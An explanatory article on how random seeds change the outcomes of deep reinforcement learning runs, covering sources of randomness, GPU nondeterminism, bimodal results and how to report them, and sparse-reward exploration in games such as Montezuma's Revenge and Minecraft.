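# How random seeds change what deep reinforcement learning agents discover

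## What does a random seed change in a reinforcement learning run?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical score for each attempt. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to train language models to solve math problems. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the program's actions from its observations. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

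Deep reinforcement learning uses random numbers at many points in training. A computer produces them with a random number generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same sequence. Training with another seed means repeating the whole training and changing only the randomness. One complete training is a run, and everything that stays fixed between runs is the recipe: the algorithm, the network's design, the environment, the settings and the amount of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar line between extrinsic sources of variation, such as settings and code, and intrinsic ones, such as seeds and the properties of the environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a recipe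 to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained program to an individual animal. One run is not enough to describe a recipe, just as one rat is not enough to describe its subspecies.

### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts in a world called the environment. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. An episode is one sequence of these steps from a starting situation to an end, such as one game. The return is the total reward over the episode. Some methods discount later rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

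The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the network's weights, written θ, determine the policy. The aim of training is to find weights that maximize the average return.

A common way to do this is the policy gradient. The agent plays a number of episodes, N, with its current policy, and the algorithm then changes the weights a little:

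$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here R(τᵢ) is the return of episode i, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more probable in situation sₜ. The update makes the actions of each episode more probable in proportion to that episode's return. The environment's rules drop out of the derivation because they do not depend on the weights. The update therefore uses only the sampled episodes, so anything the agent never tried cannot influence it.

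Most other machine learning trains on a fixed dataset. In policy gradient methods, the policy being trained generates its own data, called on-policy data, so, as OpenAI puts it, "The data distribution depends on the parameters." Deep Q-learning, another common method, also learns from the agent's own play, but it stores and reuses past experience, so its training data includes experience from earlier versions of the policy.

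### Where the randomness enters

A seed can affect a run in several places:

- The network's initial weights, which are random numbers.
- The actions during training. A policy-gradient agent samples each action from its policy. A deep Q-learning agent usually takes the action it rates highest and now and then takes a random one.
- The starting situation of each episode.
- Chance events in the environment, including the layout of levels where a program generates them.
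- The order in which training examples reach the network, or the choice of past experiences for each update.

Patterson and colleagues sort the differences a seed makes into nature, which covers those that exist before the agent has seen any data, and nurture, which covers those in the data it then sees. Many experiments vary both together. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), one seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so a difference between two runs could have come from either.

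Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested each source of chance separately. They trained deep Q-learning agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks, and gave each source its own random number generator. With every source controlled, five runs were identical, down to the network weights. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each, and each source alone was enough to make the runs diverge. Among the groups that played the ordinary, deterministic game, varying the initial weights gave the widest relative spread of final scores. However, five runs per group are too few to rank the sources reliably, and the order depended on which networks were compared. Varying the choice of past experience gave the narrowest spread for the final networks,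 but nearly as wide a spread as varying the initial weights for the best network from each run.

### Different results from the same seed

Two runs with the same seed can still give different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, split long sums into parts that they compute at the same time, and the order in which they combine those parts can change between runs.

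PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used neural network library, states that results may differ across versions of the library, across platforms, and between the main processor and the GPU, even with identical seeds. One cause is an optional feature that times several methods for the same calculation and keeps the fastest. Noise in the timing can lead it to select a different method in another run. Users can switch on deterministic operations, which are often slower.

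Language models add a complication because the software that runs them processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. The same prompt can therefore produce different text depending on how many other requests are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains this effect and remedies it with calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size.

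Rounding errors of this kind affected scores on Breakout. Nagarajan and colleagues gave one group of five agents the same initial weights, the same random numbers and a deterministic game, leaving only the GPU's arithmetic uncontrolled. The final scores still had a standard deviation of 12.41% of their mean. With infinitely precise arithmetic, the five runs would have been identical. They also ran their fully controlled program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Each machine reproduced its own result exactly, but the two machines' results differed.

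Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found a larger effect in a language model that they trained on arithmetic puzzles. They held the seed and the order of the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples for processing, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, the model solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated one configuration unchanged, all five repetitions matched bit for bit. Fixing the seed can therefore make a run repeatable on a given machine with given software, but the outcome is not necessarily due to the training recipe alone, since a change that no one would think to report can produce a different one.

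### How a small difference grows

In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions, which determine the situations the agent meets and the rewards it collects. The algorithm uses these situations and rewards to update the policy, and the updated policy chooses the next actions. Two runs that differ in a single action can therefore learn from different experience from that point on.

In a small invented example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells, with a reward of 1 in each end cell. It has three steps, so it earns a reward only if it takes all three in the same direction. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The weight starts at zero, which makes left and right equally likely. At first, the agent therefore reaches each end in an average of one episode out of eight. The other six out of eight earn nothing and, by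 the formula above, leave θ unchanged.

Agents A and B share this recipe and this starting weight, and differ only in the random numbers that pick their steps. A's first success comes at the right end and B's at the left. With an update after every episode and a step size of 0.2, A's first success raises its probability of stepping right from 50% to 57%. The shift compounds over three steps, so A now reaches the right end in 19% of episodes and the left end in fewer than 8%. After a second success on the right, A is more than five times as likely to reach the right end as the left. After ten in a row, it reaches the right end in 61% of episodes and the left end in about one in 290. If B's successes keep coming at the left end, it develops an equally strong preference for the left. Early on, a success at the other end could have reversed either agent's preference, but such successes become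 rare as the preference grows.

Neither agent has lost anything so far, because both ends give the same reward. Suppose instead that the right end gives a reward of 2. Averaged over many episodes, the updates now favour the right end when the probability of stepping right is above about 41%, and the left end when it is below that. Two early successes on the left lower B's probability of stepping right to 36%. From there, B will more often than not settle at the left end, for half the reward it could have had. OpenAI describes the same risk in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method: as training exploits the rewards already found, the policy usually becomes less random, and it may get stuck at a local optimum. Early luck can have this lasting effect here because the left end also gives a reward. If it gave none, both agents would end up at the right end, and chance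 would affect only how soon.

Real agents have far more weights, so a difference has more ways to spread. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), one update on 32 recorded steps changes a deep Q-learning agent's policy in a significant proportion of all situations, most of which were not in those 32 steps. Nagarajan and colleagues call the growth of small differences through an agent's experience the "cascading effect", which fits their Breakout curves. The agents that differed only in GPU rounding had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until the errors grew large enough to change an action. After that, their scores spread further and further apart.

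Some of this also happens in neural network training in general. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that disturbing as little as 0.01% of the weights at the start of training leads to clearly separate solutions, while the same disturbance has much less effect once 0.5% of training has passed. In reinforcement learning, the data also diverge, along with the weights, and this can happen later in training too. Feng and colleagues restored a half-trained language model exactly, changed only the random sampling from then on, and still got models that differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

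The loop that drives two runs apart also helps each agent learn, because an agent that overrates an action will try it, get a poor return and correct the mistake. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* discusses earlier experiments in which an agent had to learn from the experience of another instance of itself, without acting on its own. It failed to learn adequately, and training could become unstable even when it began as a copy of an agent that already played well. One agent's experience seems to lack the corrections that another agent needs.

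### Score, strategy and learned goal

Two finished runs can differ in how well the agent performs, what strategy it uses, and what goal it pursues when circumstances change.

An agent's score measures how well it does, usually as the average return over a set of test episodes. A strategy is a way of earning reward that an observer can tell apart from other ways by watching. In the first corridor, with equal rewards, A and B have the same score but opposite strategies. Agents can also share a strategy but score differently. For example, two agents may both head right, but one that steps right 85% of the time collects its reward in 61% of episodes, while one that steps right 95% of the time collects it in 86%. Agents with low scores can also behave differently from each other. When Patterson and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents to cross a small grid beside a cliff, some of those that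 failed sat in a corner in every episode, while others had learned to jump off the cliff at once.

The learned goal is harder to see because it shows only when things that always occurred together in training are separated. Suppose the right end of the corridor had a green wall throughout training and the agents could see it. One agent might have learned to go right and another to go towards green. We couldn't tell them apart in training, but we could by moving the green wall to the left end.

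Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the seed. They then placed each agent in mazes that held a green line and a yellow gem instead. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, and preference by which object it reached first. Most agents still navigated competently, but many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

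Because the update formula measures success only by return, agreement on one of these counts is poor evidence of agreement on another. If two strategies earn the same return, the reward favours neither. Two goals that call for the same actions in every training episode also earn the same return, so the agent's score and visible strategy will look the same whichever goal it has learned. Agents with the same goal can still behave differently. Two agents may both head for the gem by different routes, and one may take twice as long to get there.

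## How much do results vary from seed to seed?

In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, Henderson and colleagues used a policy gradient method named Trust Region Policy Optimization to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, to run. They trained it ten times with the same recipe but different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training time) in each group. The two averages were so far apart that a t-test, a standard check for differences larger than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Read literally, that p-value means that chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 600 comparisons, yet the two groups differed only in their random seeds.

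This result comes from one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. It shows that two five-run experiments on the same recipe can disagree badly, but not how often they do. The disagreement mattered because many papers had no more than five runs. Henderson and colleagues cite some that averaged fewer than five and others that reported only the best few.

How much results vary between seeds depends on the task. In the same paper, PPO averaged 3,043 on HalfCheetah over five runs, with 95% confidence bounds of 1,920 and 4,165. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it averaged 2,715, with bounds of 2,589 and 2,847.

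Results from five seeds can still be misleading. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) tested a change to the training of agents that learn a Chinese card game by playing against themselves. On seeds 1 to 5, the change improved the average result by 0.034 over the baseline, but the interval ran from −0.080 to 0.147 and so did not rule out a harmful effect. In a replication planned in advance, on seeds 6 to 10, the change lowered the average result by 0.056, and all five seeds did worse than the baseline.

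### Results that cluster in two groups

Scores vary because a trained agent can score differently each time it plays the same game, and because separate training runs can produce different agents. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured both kinds of variation in *Let's Play Again*. They trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play its game 100 times.

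In one case, all ten agents had nearly the same wide distribution of scores, so a few games from each could have made the seeds appear to differ. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten agents. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two peaks. Their mean was 2,425, with a standard error of only 54, yet it was among the scores the agents got least often. The other two algorithms did not produce these peaks, so the game was probably not the cause. Extra test games take little compute and show how good one agent is, but measuring how much agents differ requires extra training runs.

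Results are bimodal when they form two clusters with little in between. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in 250 runs of deep Q-learning on Cartpole, a simple task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs had returns near 20, no better than random actions, and about 30% had returns near 250. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-learning agents on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250, with a mean of about −425.

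Training settings influence how often each outcome occurs. On Puddle World, where an agent has to cross an area and is penalized for entering puddles, the distribution of results in the benchmark paper had peaks near −600 and −200 at every step size compared. Smaller step sizes made the better result more common but did not improve it. In a case like this, a higher average means that good runs became more frequent, but a reader who sees only the average might think every agent improved a little.

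### Why a mean with an error bar misleads

To simplify the Cartpole result, suppose 70% of runs score exactly 20 and 30% score exactly 250. The mean is then 89, and with 250 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 76 to 102. This interval is accurate for the mean, but no run scores within it. More runs would make it narrower, because it measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the runs.

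Research groups that run the same small experiment could also publish quite different results. The mean of three runs from this distribution has about a 34% chance of being 20, a 44% chance of being 97, a 19% chance of being 173 and a 3% chance of being 250.

The standard deviation does measure spread, but it can hide the smaller cluster. If a share p of runs falls in the smaller cluster and the clusters are a distance d apart, then

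$$\text{distance from the mean to the smaller cluster} = (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When runs form two tight clusters of unequal size, the smaller cluster lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. A band of one standard deviation around the mean therefore leaves that cluster out, however many runs there are. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) gives a real example from a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. 30% of PPO runs failed, and the band around the mean did not include them.

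### How many runs does it take to see a failure?

If an outcome occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it occurs in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several cases, and its last column gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once.

| How common the outcome is | Missed by 3 runs | By 5 runs | By 10 runs | By 30 runs | Runs needed |
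|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 20% of runs | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 30% of runs | 34% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% | 9 |

The 5% row matches an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. With the settings used there, deep Q-learning did very badly on Puddle World in about one run in 20. Patterson and colleagues drew ten runs that happened to include no failures. Their average was too high, the algorithm looked consistent, and four of the intervals they calculated from the sample missed the true mean. In this example, about 20 runs gave accurate intervals and 30 gave an accurate mean. Twenty runs seems a little optimistic as a general rule, since that many would still miss a 5% outcome 36% of the time.

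*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to develop reinforcement learning algorithms, uses three seeds for most of its results but reports ten for Mountain Car because the outcomes there were bimodal. Eight runs solved the task, with returns between −121 and −154, and two stayed at −200, the score for failure. Three runs picked at random from those ten would all be successes 47% of the time.

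Missed outcomes can also lead researchers to rank algorithms wrongly. For the benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs to tune and compare them. With three runs, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly between 7% of the time (Cartpole) and 54% of the time (Cliff World, the grid beside a cliff). With 30 runs, the error rate was still 22% on one task, and with 100 it was at most 1%. Cartpole had the lowest error rate despite its two clusters, so a wide spread causes fewer ranking errors when the algorithms differ a lot.

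### Which summaries help?

For a single task, the simplest remedy is to show every run. Tanaka and Mahmood plot all 100 learning curves faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Another option is a performance profile, which shows the share of runs that score above each value. For the simplified Cartpole example, the profile would drop from 100% to 30% at a score of 20 and stay flat until 250, so the two clusters would be easy to see.

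A tolerance interval is a range that should contain a chosen share of all future runs, such as 90%. It is wider when estimated from few runs, but unlike a confidence interval, its width does not shrink towards zero as runs accumulate.

A bootstrap interval for the average score doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. From n scores, a program draws n at random, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. But the program can only redraw scores already in the sample, so if ten runs all succeeded, the interval will not reflect any failures they missed.

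Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a version of the bootstrap for collections of tasks, which redraws runs separately within each task and then combines them. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see what a typical study would have found. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median, the usual summary for these games. The bootstrap intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

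Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks, treated the results as the true values, and checked how often confidence intervals from smaller samples missed them. Bootstrap intervals needed between 10 and 100 runs per algorithm and task to be trustworthy, depending on how the tasks were weighted. Reliably identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs. Part of the disagreement is probably because Jordan and colleagues compared the means of many algorithms at once.

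The interquartile mean is a poor choice for studying failures on a single task. If 20% of runs fail, it discards every failed run. In the simplified Cartpole example it comes to 43, which describes the runs no better than 89 did. Patterson and colleagues make this objection using the game Lunar Lander, where some deep Q-learning agents flew off into space and collected huge penalties. They think the measure is most useful across many games, where it stops a few trivial or nearly impossible ones from dominating the result. Its designers also intended it for that purpose.

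### What has changed since 2017?

Reporting has improved somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that 3 to 10 runs were typical. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review, describes 5 to 20 runs with a mean and standard deviation as standard practice, though it still calls reproducibility a significant concern. Researchers also have better statistical tools, including a free software library from Agarwal and colleagues. But the usual number of runs is still too small to detect uncommon failures, and reporting a mean and standard deviation hides those that do appear.

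Computing time is the main obstacle to running more seeds. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard procedure. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an experiment needs roughly 16(σ/Δ)² runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ, so halving the difference quadruples the runs. For the language models in *What Broke & Why* (2026), detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 99 runs per method.

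The variation is still large in widely used algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses past experience, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were consistent with a bell curve. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks that all the algorithms could learn to some degree, the spread averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. It was 12% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, but 18% for its successor, TD-MPC2. In their tests of ordinary supervised learning, which trains on a fixed set of labelled examples, the spread never exceeded 5%.

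An algorithm can score higher without being much more consistent from seed to seed. Rainbow, which adds several improvements to deep Q-learning, scored far higher than the original on five Atari games, and its near-worst runs generally beat the original's near-best. But the spread of its scores was about the same, at 14% compared with 17% for the original.

The amount of variation between seeds differs widely across other recent studies. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from about 26% to 67% across seeds of one method for reaching goals with sparse rewards, although the runs had looked similar in training. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), where agents learned to reach goals from a fixed dataset, the standard deviation between seeds was typically only about five to seven percentage points. This fits the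 idea that much of the variation comes from agents gathering their own data, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and algorithms also differed.

### How much of the variation is avoidable?

A training method can give different results from seed to seed even when the software is deterministic. In *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on a robot simulator, runs with the same seed match exactly, but the final return across five different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

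Some of the variation has a cause that engineers can remove. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. They chose the five tasks with the highest relative variation and trained 40 agents on each. On the task of making a two-legged robot walk, most of the variation came from a few runs that failed to learn early on, most of which never recovered. The other runs had scores similar to one another.

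To test whether bad starts explained the variation, the researchers trained pairs of agents with the same initial weights and initial experience but different randomness afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so the starting point had little effect on how well an agent did. This is compatible with the Breakout experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which changing only the initial weights made runs diverge, because a different start can change the course of a run without determining how well it scores. Starting with an image-processing network that had already learned useful features did not reduce the variation much.

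The failed runs had a numerical problem. The agent's network passes its output through tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the result sets how hard each joint pushes. Training adjusts the network's weights according to the slope of this function. The slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5, where the weights hardly change. All the walking agents seem to have started with outputs that were too large. Most recovered, but in the failed runs the outputs stayed near −1 or 1 and learning stalled.

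The most effective single remedy was to rescale the values in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed overall size. Bjorck and colleagues combined this with a penalty on large outputs and some extra early training on images. In 40 new runs of the walking task, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6 and the average return rose from 769 to 964. Across all five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82. With further changes aimed at sparse rewards, the average standard deviation fell more than threefold across 21 tasks, although returns fell on a few of them.

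It is less clear how well these remedies work for other algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood tried the same rescaling, along with another common form of normalization, on PPO and SAC. For PPO, this generally narrowed the spread or raised the scores, but for SAC the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They kept each algorithm's default settings, so retuning might have helped. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent algorithm they tested, scored below 200 out of 1,000 in its near-best runs on 17 of 48 tasks, so its consistency on those tasks is not useful.

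Fixing numerical problems still leaves some variation between seeds that seems to come from the task. After Bjorck and colleagues made their first set of fixes, four of the five tasks with the highest standard deviation had sparse rewards, where an agent learns little until it happens to succeed.

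## Why do some runs find a rare reward and others never do?

An agent can learn from a sparse reward only after reaching it at least once, and that first success depends on chance. Some runs reach the reward early, while others end without ever reaching it. The share of runs that succeed depends on how likely each episode is to reach the reward and whether that likelihood changes during training.

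### The wait for a first reward

Suppose each episode reaches the reward with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The formula used earlier for missed outcomes then gives the share of runs that never reach it in N episodes:

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each episode has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the reward, about 74% of runs will still have missed it after 300,000 episodes, 37% after one million and 5% after three million. The luckiest 5% find it within about 51,000 episodes. A researcher who stopped every run at 700,000 episodes would see about half succeed, even though no agent was better than another.

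When a reward requires a long sequence of actions, p is very small. In the corridor from the first section, an untrained agent that must step right 20 times in a row succeeds about once in a million episodes. We can reasonably treat p as constant there, because an episode without a reward leaves the policy unchanged. Seeds can also give runs different values of p. If the initial weights made a step right 60% likely instead of 50%, the agent would succeed about once in 27,000 episodes.

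Researchers often study this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player explores a pyramid of rooms. The first reward is a key. To get it, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

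Deep Q-learning scored zero on this game after 200 million frames, or about 50 million steps. A random agent would have found the key roughly a hundred times in that many steps, so the time needed to find it by chance doesn't fully explain the failure. A deep Q-learning agent takes few random actions, so it may reach the key less often than a random agent. It may also learn too little from a rare success to repeat it.

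### When exploration fades

If the chance of success changes during training, and episode i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the share of runs that never succeed is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

When the chances add up to a finite total, this product never falls to zero, so some runs fail however long they train. For example, if p starts at one in a million and halves every 500,000 episodes, the total is about 0.72, and about 49% of runs never find the reward. If the chance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/i, the total grows without limit and every run eventually succeeds, but the wait can be very long. With pᵢ = 0.1/i, training ten times longer reduces the share of runs that haven't yet found the reward by only about a fifth.

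Exploration can fade because the policy becomes less random, or because the agent stops receiving a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), computes this bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output from the agent's observations. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the agent sees them more often.

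An agent may use up part of the exploration bonus in one area, drift elsewhere and never return to explore beyond that area. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) gives an extreme example. Its agent normally earns bonuses for visiting places it hasn't yet visited in its current life in the game. When the researchers never reset the record of visited places, the agent earned no reward in Montezuma's Revenge. The RND bonus also fades over training but works much better, so the outcome probably depends on what the agent learns before the bonus disappears.

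Rewards the agent has already found can make others harder to reach. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of opening easier doors that give a reward immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent had too little incentive to save keys and did so only rarely, by chance.

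Go-Explore, another exploration method, saves the places it has visited in an archive, returns to one of them and explores from there. As the archive grows, the method selects each place less often. Carlson (2026) proved in *TopoExplore* that Go-Explore's chance of entering a particular unexplored chamber in the next episode is at most a constant divided by the number of saved places. Carlson's method adds a bonus for places on the edge of a region that the agent has surrounded but not entered. Once the method has detected such a region and ruled out the false entrances, its chance of entering the region stays above a fixed level as the archive grows. On a finite grid, both methods eventually explore everything, so the advantage of Carlson's method is speed.

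### Why success comes suddenly

As in the short corridor, each success makes the next one more likely. The effect can be much stronger when a success takes more steps. In the 20-step corridor, with the single weight and step size used earlier, one success raises the probability of a step right from 50% to 88%. The agent then succeeds in about 8% of episodes, so it needs about 13 episodes on average to get its second reward, compared with a million for its first.

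This jump is so large because all the cells share one weight, so each step right also teaches the agent to step right in the other 19 cells. If every cell had its own weight, one success would raise the chance only from one in a million to about one in 400,000. The agent would still improve, but it would need many more successes to reach the same chance. A real network shares some of what it learns between situations, so it probably falls between these two cases.

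### Ray interference

Sharing weights can also slow learning. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) use this in *Ray Interference* to explain plateaus, the long flat stretches in some learning curves. The effect requires two conditions. Skills must interfere, so that an update that improves one makes another worse, and the agent must learn more slowly at skills it performs badly. The second condition often holds with on-policy data, because an agent that rarely succeeds collects few useful examples.

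Their simplest case has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly. One weight makes the same action more likely in both situations, so the two skills compete for it. Let g₁ stand for J₁(1 − J₁), which is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, and let g₂ be the same quantity for J₂. For very small steps and updates averaged over all possible samples,

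$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the labels swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from its own successes at the skill. It is about 640 times larger at a success rate of 50% than at 1%. The second term is the interference. If J₁ is 30% and J₂ is 5%, then J₁ rises while J₂ falls. The interference disappears as J₁ approaches 100%, but by then J₂ is lower than it was at the start and improves very slowly.

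A small imbalance at the start can therefore determine which skill an agent learns first and how long it takes to learn the other. In simulations by Schaul and colleagues that started with low success rates, about 20% of the on-policy runs went through a very flat plateau, and runs with unbalanced starts were more likely to have one. With eight skills, runs went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The effect vanished when each skill had its own network, or when the agents were trained on data from random actions.

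This explains slow runs better than runs that never succeed. In the two-skill equations, the only stable outcome is success at both skills, so every run that starts with some chance at each eventually succeeds at both. But a real agent learns from a limited number of episodes and may not succeed at the weaker skill even once during a plateau. If it doesn't, it faces the waiting problem again, with a lower p than it started with.

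The evidence for ray interference in large tasks is also weaker. Schaul and colleagues demonstrated it in small decision problems but only hypothesized that it causes plateaus in Atari games. They acknowledge that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill helps them learn others. Runs can stall for other reasons, such as the numerical problem that Bjorck and colleagues found in walking robots. Carlson's archive methods explore with random actions instead of a learned policy, so there are no skills to interfere with each other, yet many of their runs miss distant rooms.

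### How far do runs get in Montezuma's Revenge?

Many methods get through the early part of the game, but their results differ after that. PPO without a novelty bonus averaged 2,497 points in Burda and colleagues' experiments. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), versions of Rainbow with different bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often went further, while a version that explored only through occasional random actions did poorly. Bonuses make a larger difference to the number of rooms an agent sees. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without one.

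Runs with the same bonus can still differ a lot. In one of Burda and colleagues' experiments, the average return reached 7,570, while one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level, completed it once and had a best return of 17,500. They also found that an average over five seeds differed greatly from a later average over ten different seeds with the best settings. They think that a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, largely determine the results and produce many outliers. Changes to the code between the two experiments may also explain some of the difference.

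A run can also succeed by an unnecessarily long route. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020), agents first explored without the game's rewards and then trained for chosen tasks, such as crossing a particular room. Some fetched an extra key from another room before crossing. The researchers counted two failures in five runs with their own exploration method and five in five with RND.

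Carlson ran Go-Explore and TopoExplore on the same 50 seeds, enough to show when runs succeed. Within 60 million frames, 62% of Go-Explore runs and 60% of TopoExplore runs reached the last room of the first level. The successful runs took a median of 42 million and 43 million frames, respectively. If the chance of arrival had been constant from the start, the medians would have been about 23 million.

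The late arrivals make sense because an agent has to get through many other rooms first, so its total wait is the sum of many shorter ones. If a task consists of k equally difficult stages, each with a constant chance of success, the standard deviation of the total wait is 1/√k of its mean. Relative to the mean, runs therefore differ less than they would if reaching the room depended on a single rare event. In the TopoExplore runs, about 30% reached the last room in the first 43 million frames and another 30% in the final 17 million. Many of the remaining 40% would probably have reached it with more time.

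### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, a player must collect materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained an algorithm called DreamerV3 to do this without human examples. The agent earned a reward for each of 12 milestones, ending with the diamond, and every episode took place in a newly generated world.

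In the first version of the paper, 24 of 40 agents, each trained with a different seed, found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. The first diamond came after 29 million steps, and diamonds became more frequent as training progressed. Still, the 40 agents collected diamonds in only 50 episodes, and the most successful agent did so in six.

This split is weak evidence of which agents were better. If the 50 successes had fallen at random among 40 equally good agents, about 11 agents would have had none, compared with the actual 16. An agent with six or more successes would have appeared in only about 6% of such experiments, so the agents probably differed somewhat. Even so, luck could account for most of the division between the 24 agents that succeeded and the 16 that never did.

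In a later version of the paper, all ten DreamerV3 runs found a diamond within 100 million steps. If each run still had a 60% chance, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Hafner and colleagues had changed some of the algorithm's settings, but the results do not show which change mattered. Even at the end of training, though, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

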